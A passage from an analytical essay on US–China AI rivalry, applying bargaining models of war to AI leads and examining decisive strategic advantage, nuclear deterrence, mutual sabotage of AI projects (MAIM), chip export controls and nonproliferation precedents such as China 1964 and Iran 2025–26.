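*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's AI program might not be feasible. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the paper also argues that either country might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba, to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It says this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

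When the stakes are ordinary, destruction on a nuclear scale is large relative to them. This makes d large, so a moderate American lead that grows steadily probably wouldn't lead to war. But d would be smaller if Beijing thought the alternative to war was permanent subjugation. An American lead is therefore most likely to provoke an attack just as it nears the size its advocates would consider decisive.

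### When both sides expect the lead to fade

If the follower is catching up, the roles reverse, and A is the declining state. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning today, both sides expect this to fall to 50%, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Today, A's acceptable share runs from 0.7 to 0.9. After B has caught up, it will run from 0.4 to 0.6.

This gives B a reason to stall, because dragging out the talks raises the share it can keep from at most 0.3 of the prize to at least 0.4. It also makes any agreement signed at the peak fragile. If the agreement gives A 0.75, B will later have 0.25 when it could get 0.4 by fighting, and it will demand new terms. The largest share for A that B would still respect later is 0.6, but A could get more than that by fighting today, so no fixed share will satisfy both A now and B later. A would need terms that decline over time, or a payment in advance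 that B couldn't take back.

Stalling can be risky for B, because A now has a motive for preventive war. In Powell's version, if A is patient and faces this 30-point decline, it would rather fight now if war destroyed less than about 23% of the prize. B also has reason to doubt an agreement, since A may use its advantage before losing it, even after signing. But if the war would be nuclear, A is unlikely to fight over ordinary stakes, so B can stall fairly safely.

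In 1953, when the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about what it would cost to deter Moscow indefinitely. He worried that the expense would drive the United States into war or some form of dictatorship, and that it would then have to consider starting the war at the best moment it could choose. Powell uses the letter to show that the standard model leaves out the cost of maintaining defenses in peacetime. Staying ahead in AI is expensive too. If a settlement let both countries spend less on the race, each would have a reason to sign that didn't depend on who was ahead.

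Limits on AI raise a further difficulty because computing power is a source of future power. If China accepts a cap on data centers, it will be weaker the next time the United States makes a demand. Fearon thinks fear of being weakened in this way was one of the main reasons Finland refused Soviet demands in 1939. Powell's analysis suggests that small steps are safer. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side never reaches a point where it would rather fight, whereas a single concession that shifts power sharply can lead to war. A cap that tightened in stages might therefore be easier to agree on than an immediate freeze.

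### Hidden programs and promises of restraint

In these examples both states can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that this assumption matters because most large, rapid power shifts come from military investments that states choose to make. If a rival can detect such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the rival can't detect it, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

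The online appendix to their paper compares the cost of investing with the discounted improvement in what a state could get from a war. If the improvement is no larger than the cost, the state gains nothing by arming secretly. The investment also takes time to pay off, and this delay gives the rival a window for preventive war, as the political scientist David Lake explained in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. Lake was discussing the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Washington justified by weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

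AI investment is only partly visible. A data center is hard to hide, but a company can more easily conceal a better training method or a decision to use a new model only internally. The secrecy that protects a lead from copying could therefore make an attack more likely, since Beijing would have to guess how far ahead the Americans were.

But better information doesn't always calm a rival. Powell notes that Britain began the 1930s deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and grew more willing to fight as it learned what they were. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage against them if it gained one. If they were already very confident that it would gain such an advantage and use it against them, reassurance would be difficult and might take technical breakthroughs.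 The paper considers it more realistic that adversaries would remain quite uncertain, in which case showing restraint might keep their fears below the level at which they would start a conflict.

*Hedging for Better Bets* is more optimistic about power shifts in general. In its model, the declining state doesn't know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment, short of war, gives a hostile rising state less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This can prevent war even when the shift is large. If the result carries over to AI, China could do some hedging against an American lead and still eventually settle, so Washington should be careful about treating such hedging as a refusal.

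A leader can also shrink the shift in power. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way of removing the motive for preventive war. The equivalent in AI might be to share chips or slow down. Either would make an attack less likely, but would also give up part of the lead.

### When losing control would hurt both sides

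The standard model assumes the winner gets something worth having. If an AI race could end in a disaster for everyone, failing to agree becomes worse for both sides, and the range of acceptable deals widens. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning the race and racing costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value. Acceptable deals then give A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. Adding a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost each side as much as the entire prize raises each side's expected cost to 0.3 and widens the range to between 0.3 and 0.9.

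The wider range makes a deal easier to find but harder for the leader to dictate. With q = 0.5 and k = 1, A now needs a power ratio above 4, rather than 1.5, before its threat to walk away is believable. If only A believed in the danger, only A's cost would rise, and the range would run from 0.3 to 0.7. B could then hold out for terms that A would otherwise have rejected. A leader that tries to persuade its rival that AI is dangerous therefore also protects its bargaining position.

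*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that a shared danger makes states more careful. It compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that considers a first strike has a probability π of disarming its enemy, and suffers damage D if it fails. If acting costs I, the prize has to be worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

The more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize must be to justify risking it. With even odds of success, every 10 additional units of damage raise the required prize by 10. In the race to AGI, by contrast, a state that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival's system causes it. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the choice between waiting and deploying, and even an enormous potential catastrophe doesn't make either state slower to deploy.

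This result holds only if the rival would continue even if the other state stopped. An agreement that stopped both states would remove the danger, so its value would still grow with D. A shared danger therefore widens the bargaining range for mutual limits that both sides can verify, but it gives neither side much reason to stop alone.

In other models, too, mutual restraint can serve both states' interests. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states choosing between racing and pausing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will. If that is right, a lead contributes little to a settlement, and the two governments instead need a way to assure each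 other that they have stopped. But the description applies only if both governments are rational and informed, which here means that both accept that racing is dangerous enough to make mutual restraint preferable.

### What the model leaves out

A deal that is good for a country can be bad for its government. Powell shows how this can cause a war that neither country as a whole would want. Suppose a deal is worth 0.5 to the state but leaves its government with only a 50% chance of staying in power. War is worth 0.45 to the state, and victory would raise that chance to 80%. If being out of power is worth nothing to the government, it values the deal at 0.25 and the war at 0.36, so it fights. Superintelligence could make this problem worse because, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, whoever controlled it would also gain unprecedented power at home.

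The model also requires the two sides to roughly agree on their relative strength. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. States may disagree because they hide their capabilities. With AI, they could also reach different conclusions from the same evidence, because no war has yet shown what a twelve-month lead is worth.

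We couldn't be sure whether a particular negotiation would succeed even if we knew p and the costs exactly. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so chance partly determines whether a given dispute ends in fighting. Likewise, a leader above the threshold in this model has a chance of getting better terms, but also runs some risk of a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Below the threshold, it shouldn't expect its threats to improve its terms.

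## How long a lead would give one state decisive power over another

Some advocates aim well above this threshold, at a lead so large that the rival could no longer resist. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, which a state can have without using. How large the lead must be depends on what rivals can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require safety from every attack that others could mount. The United States and Russia, for example, can destroy each other, but neither can dominate the other.

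Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that how much a lead between AI projects matters depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If two projects are six months apart, the first would finish a two-week takeoff long before the second began, whereas in a ten-year takeoff they would overlap for nearly the whole period. According to a 2020 blog summary of the relevant chapter, a project that reached strong superintelligence only months before anyone else might have enough time to deal with its competitors.

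### From thirty years to a few months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to estimate from history how long a lead would need to be. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He then argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier.

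Kokotajlo compared armies from different years using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, equivalent to a power ratio of 9 in the simplest contest function above. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough in 1939, three years would be enough if progress were ten times faster, and about four months if it were 100 times faster.

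The table uses his conversion to show how many years of industrial-era progress each of several leads would equal. He estimates that a lead equal to 30 or more of those years would be decisive.

| Lead | Progress 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 24 months | 20 years | 60 years | 200 years |
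| 36 months | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

A lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic's figure, would thus be too short at the slowest of these speeds and far longer than necessary at the fastest. In his scenario, Kokotajlo mistakenly equates a lead that has narrowed to six months with 15 to 150 years, but his multipliers give 5 to 50 years.

No country got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution, but he argued that a leading AI project could, by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's published ones. Its advantage would then grow even if the rest of the world combined innovated faster. Britain had tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed, but he thought a single project would leak less than an entire economy. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States. He put the chance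 that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later concluded that this part of the argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A leader with 36 secret discoveries is three years ahead of a follower that makes one a month. If the follower speeds up to ten a month, the same 36 discoveries give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 360 to stay three years ahead.

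Whether the leader can keep a three-year lead depends on where its ideas come from. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, both accelerate in the same way and the leader stays three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they speed up. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration reaches both projects at once, and the lead shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the 20th century.

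He did not retract the thresholds. He still thought it plausible that a thirty-year lead had been enough since the Industrial Revolution, and that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, though he admitted he hadn't investigated either claim in detail. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. So four months to three years is still a rough guess at the lead needed for a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to get that far ahead.

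Amodei says a three-year gap "could be" like medieval swordsmen facing Marines, but he doesn't derive this. The two armies are roughly 500 years apart, so each year of AI progress would have to be worth more than 160 years of ordinary military progress, which is beyond the top of Kokotajlo's range. Amodei pictures a virtual country of 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence.

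### From better models to a stronger army

Amodei's Marines already have their rifles, ships and training, but a country with better AI models would still have to design, test and build weapons, get them to its forces, train people or robots to use them, and work out new tactics. AI can most obviously speed up design, software development and intelligence analysis, and it can replace some tests with simulations. Construction, the supply of materials and large military exercises are harder to speed up.

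James Fearon, whose model of war appears above, examines these delays in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to set up the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production and use. People and agencies would disagree about many of those decisions and withhold information from one another. Fearon therefore suspects the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defense industry radically more efficient, which depends more on its government and society than on its models. In another chapter, Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely after it arrives.

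Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to become useful, with four years for research and design, three for production, and three for fielding, training and doctrine. If AI made only the research and design ten times faster, the weapon would still take 6.4 years. A follower two years behind would have equally good models more than four years before it had to face the weapon, leaving plenty of time to look for a countermeasure. But if AI made every step ten times faster, the weapon would be ready after one year, a year before the follower had the models. So the same two-year lead could be nearly useless or very dangerous, depending on whether AI also speeds up production and fielding.

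Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Amodei argues that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models are now strategically important tools. But he is describing his own company's product, and disrupting a bank or a power grid falls far short of disarming a country. Fearon thinks a state that could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and targeting would gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without alerting the enemy. If both sides had such abilities, each might trust its own systems less and hesitate to start a complicated operation.

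### The rival's surviving nuclear weapons

A large technological lead does not guarantee control over a nuclear-armed country. North Korea's population is 7% of the United States' and its economy is tiny, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States, despite its superiority, has also failed to make North Korea stop developing them. For a lead over China to be decisive, the United States would have to take away China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability.

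Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might give one state decisive power over another in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the communications through which leaders order a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back.

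Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. They are also so quiet that nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, and underwater drones could extend the search. But such a search would require an enormous number of sensors and drones, some in waters where China could sabotage them. China could also broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys and keep the real ones close to home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

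A paper from OpenAI describes a hypothetical future in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. When the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows that a navy could be committed for decades to submarines designed on the assumption that they could stay hidden. The leading state would still have to manufacture the new sensors and put them in the water.

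Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Chinese and Russian missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is well suited to finding vehicles in them. Most public studies assume that the attacker would then bombard the area around each launcher with nuclear weapons, so narrowing the search area would also reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs. The defender could put nets over roads, deploy dummy trucks and drive its launchers faster. None of these measures requires advanced AI, so a state that is behind could protect its launchers without catching up in AI.

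Missile defense has to track and hit warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors they use up. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance.

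Cutting off a rival's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand that was meant to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on command systems would be most useful for delaying retaliation while other forces found and destroyed the weapons.

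The attacker would have to succeed at nearly all of this on the first try. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance against each. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate such odds, because nobody can test the thousands of steps together in the real world. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data may be impossible for any computer, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

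AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the danger more seriously, arguing that an attacker with a working missile defense may not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. If the rival had 300 warheads, a first strike destroyed 95% of them, and missile defense stopped 80% of the rest, three would get through. That would still be a catastrophe, but a much smaller one than 300 would cause.

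Specialists disagree about how much that difference matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a 10% remnant of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating enough to deter an attack. The United States has long sought to limit the damage anyway, since losing two cities is better than losing twenty. In the bargaining model, a state that can limit the damage loses less by fighting, which makes its threats more believable. A lead could therefore increase a state's leverage well before it became decisive.

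In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks a first strike could become feasible if AI made large satellite networks much cheaper and sped up military research and development. The necessary technologies, including space-based missile defense, are already known but too expensive or too slow to deploy at scale. On this view, a country would need a lead in building and launching hardware, which a country ahead only in AI models may not have.

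### Could a short lead widen fast enough?

Many doubt that a lead would last long enough to give one state decisive power over another. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and thinks China is behind the United States, "but not by years". He expects Chinese companies to follow closely if an American one builds superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no reason the United States would keep its monopoly, since it couldn't keep the one it had on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that being first to the bomb clearly mattered in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much being second, third or fourth mattered in the Cold War.

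The usual reply is that AI could begin to improve itself, so that a small gap in time becomes an enormous gap in ability. A leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its follower if abilities double every six months, 64 times as capable if they double every month, and over 4,000 times as capable if they double twice a month. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers eight possible futures and mentions the argument that such a lead could reinforce itself until catching up was effectively impossible, but treats this as an extreme case. If breakthroughs were easy to copy, a United States that reached superintelligence first would hold its advantage only briefly.

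These ratios measure what the models can do, which the leader would still have to put to use. Winter-Levy compares how fast a state turns AI progress into an advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, they are vulnerable for a time. A network of ocean sensors or interceptors would take years to build, in plain view, so China would have time to respond. Better analysis of intelligence that the United States already collects is more worrying, because it requires little new hardware and China might not notice it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani both accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusions.

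Even then, a president would have to act on the result. Lalwani imagines an AI system that reports, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Acting on that report would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on the output of a system that nobody had been able to test.

### Does a settlement need this much?

A settlement does not require a decisive strategic advantage, and an American attempt to gain one could make an agreement harder to reach. What a smaller lead can obtain from a nuclear-armed rival depends at least as much on the rival's interests as on its weakness. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which states bid by accepting risk, so a state fighting for its survival can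 outbid a much stronger one.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on what Washington asks for. Beijing is unlikely to risk nuclear war to avoid sharing test results or reporting accidents, so a modest lead, or even no lead, might be enough to get such terms. Beijing might well risk nuclear war to avoid permanent inferiority or a threat to Communist Party rule. If Fearon is right, even a very large lead would not reliably get Beijing to accept terms that would lead to either.

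Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in grave danger no matter who wins, because the threatened countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. China, for example, could disperse its weapons, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or automate more of the launch decision. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed when they are less confident in their second-strike forces.

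In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise Washington to focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI instead of on winning the race. Fearon sees preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons as one area where the two powers might cooperate, for reasons that have little to do with who is ahead. Such weapons would endanger both powers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat. But he expects such an agreement to be much harder to police, because the research that could produce a weapon also produces medicines.

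## Whether stopping others from building AI takes a smaller lead

Stopping a terrorist group or a reckless company from building dangerous AI is a much smaller task than subduing China, so it might take a much smaller lead. An enforcer can stop a country from training a model without defeating that country. It only has to find the project and then disable it or cut off a resource it needs. Israel could never have occupied Iraq, but in 1981 it destroyed the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in a single air raid.

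Stopping others from building AI depends less on a lead in models than on good intelligence on the target, a way of reaching it, and protection against retaliation. A country could have all three even if its AI companies were only level with their rivals, and a two-year lead would not guarantee them.

The enforcer also has to keep succeeding. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous project takes 24 months and that an enforcer has a 10% chance of discovering it each month. The project then has an 8% chance of finishing undetected. With ten independent projects, the chance that at least one finishes undetected is 56%. If better methods cut the work to six months, a single project has a 53% chance of finishing undetected. Stopping others therefore gets harder as AI gets faster and cheaper to build, even if the enforcer stays just as far ahead.

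### How the target changes the margin

A government needs no lead over other countries to control companies within its borders, since it can license them, fine them or shut them down. To reach companies and armed groups abroad, it must find them, which is the hard part, and get help from the governments that host them. A lead helps mainly by giving governments time. If a small group can build only what the best companies built two years earlier, governments have two years to learn what a new capability can do and to prepare defenses.

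A small state is harder to stop because it can bury its facilities and retaliate against neighbors or shipping. The enforcer needs clear military superiority over the target and needs the other great powers to stay out of the fight.

Using force to stop a nuclear-armed rival from building AI takes a much larger lead than stopping a rival without nuclear weapons. An American raid on a Chinese data center might start a nuclear war, and carrying one out safely would take about as much superiority as dominating China outright. The remaining options, secret sabotage and control over supplies, might work with a smaller lead.

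### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major AI powers can already sabotage one another's projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a state that launches a nuclear attack first still suffers devastating retaliation. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, in theory none makes the bid.

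A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and then secretly interfere with it through hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort.

They think states already have this power because AI projects are exposed. The largest training runs take place in a few enormous buildings above ground, which nobody can reliably defend against modern missiles. Burying the buildings would add years to construction and not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A saboteur also doesn't need good AI. Russia, for example, has no company near the frontier but has capable hackers and missiles.

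*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this kind of standoff as a possible default and lists some precedents: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but not that sabotage reliably stops them. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and Iran went on to enrich uranium nearly to weapons grade.

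If sabotage works, the follower can also use it to stop the leader from building AI. Suppose the United States expected to gain decisive power once it was 24 months ahead, but China would sabotage its projects once the lead reached 15 months. The United States would then have to get a settlement with a lead of less than 15 months, or first make its projects much harder to sabotage.

MAIM also gives the leader no claim to better terms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state in a race tries to slow its rival, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. Each side might hold back, as it would under a settlement, but only as long as it feared the other's sabotage.

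### Doubts about deterrence by sabotage

Several critics accept that states will be tempted to sabotage each other but doubt that this produces stable deterrence. Wildeford takes this view in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the theory has no clear line that states must not cross, and that rivals couldn't monitor such a line anyway.

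AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress as well as MAIM requires. A satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show what the chips inside are doing, so China could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

Covert sabotage works best if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault, but then the victim learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. If the victim suspects sabotage but doesn't know who was responsible, it may retaliate against the wrong country.

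MIRI also questions whether sabotage can prevent progress at all. A developer can keep copies of its models and spread its computing over many sites. A leader that is twelve months ahead and loses three months to an attack is still nine months ahead. The follower would have to attack repeatedly, and the leader would learn from each attack.

Better defenses might make the standoff more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI*, improved monitoring could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. China would then have to either tolerate an American project it feared or bomb it.

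Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also build data centers far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Because they think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, they want stabilizing measures to manage that impulse.

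This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Washington could simply decline to take part. It is a weaker answer to MIRI, which agrees that states won't sit idle. A state determined to stop a project may only delay it. The proposed remedies also require the two governments to negotiate inspections, so a stable version of MAIM already needs part of the agreement that sabotage was supposed to replace.

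### Starving a project of chips

Controlling the supply of chips could reduce the military superiority needed to stop others from building AI. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. An enforcer that controls exports of these chips and machines can hold back a project without knowing exactly where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to the material for nuclear weapons, which governments track to keep it from terrorists and rogue states.

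Stopping others from building AI depends on a lead in chip manufacturing. A coalition holds that lead, and the United States relies on the Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese governments to enforce it. Against a small state with no chip industry, this advantage is close to absolute, and using it carries little risk of war.

The advantage is much less effective against China, whose models are only months behind despite its far smaller supply of computing power. The gap might well be smaller without controls, but they haven't denied China capable AI. Controls also weaken as training methods improve. For example, if the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in four years without buying another chip.

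Export controls also don't stop a country from using chips that it already has, makes itself or smuggles in. They don't stop anyone from using a model that somebody else has trained and released, either. A terrorist group doesn't need a large data center if it can download a dangerous model and run it on rented computers.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains why supply controls depend on other suppliers. She treats the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of interactions among buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the states that try to block sales. Without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete. China could become the alternative supplier for AI. If it exported enough good chips, the United States could no longer keep chips from a third country's AI project without China's help.

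### What enforcers achieved against nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of states trying to deny others a technology. More than 30 countries have explored building them, and nine have them today. The table compares some cases in which outsiders tried to stop a program or seriously considered doing so.

| Target | Enforcer's margin | Other great powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
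| China, 1963–64 | Nearly 30,000 American warheads to none | The Soviet Union would not join in | No strike, and a Chinese test in October 1964 |
| South Korea, 1970s | Seoul relied on American troops | France, the supplier, went along | South Korea gave up a plant for extracting plutonium |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | Taipei relied on American arms and reactor fuel | No rival protector | Taiwan shut down its research reactor |
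| Iraq, 1981 | Israel could reach and bomb the reactor | The United States joined the UN's condemnation | Iraq lost the reactor and turned to a secret program |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel could reach and bomb the reactor | Washington knew in advance and did not object | Syria lost the reactor and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Iran, 2025–26 | The United States and Israel could bomb almost at will | No great power fought for Iran | Heavy damage, with the enriched uranium unaccounted for |

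The Chinese case is the strongest evidence that a large lead may not be enough to stop another country's program. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed it from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2001). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone, but they were still willing to explore joint action with Moscow.

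A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. American intelligence was also incomplete. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used uranium, so a strike might have missed an important part of the program. Soviet consent would have made a strike less dangerous, but Johnson might still not have ordered one.

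The United States did not need to bomb its allies to stop their nuclear programs, because it could threaten to withdraw its protection. It warned South Korea that a nuclear program would put the whole security relationship at risk. In Taiwan it had an informant, a deputy director of the nuclear research institute, who fled to the United States in 1988 with evidence of the program. Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that keeping both allies and enemies from getting nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy after 1945, and that the United States pursued it through treaties, coercion and security guarantees.

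Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) collects responses by several historians and political scientists to Gavin and to related work. Hal Brands finds Gavin's argument mostly persuasive, but wonders how much credit in a country like South Korea belongs to the American guarantee and how much to the troops stationed there. The forum also reviews an article by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Washington failed to prevent a bomb in these countries, but pressed each government not to test or reveal it. Other priorities often intervened. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, as saying of Pakistan's program that the United States would "set that aside for the time being".

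This kind of pressure depends on how much the ally needs its protector. A lead in AI might increase that need but doesn't create it. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that such pressure is becoming less effective.

### Iran since 2025

In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and the White House's *Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) declared the program destroyed. The two countries went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting the nuclear program never got under way, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

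The strikes wrecked buildings and also ended most inspections. Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 it still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. By the agency's usual measure, the highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

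The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. Iran told inspectors about the plant shortly before the first strikes, but they never got to see it.

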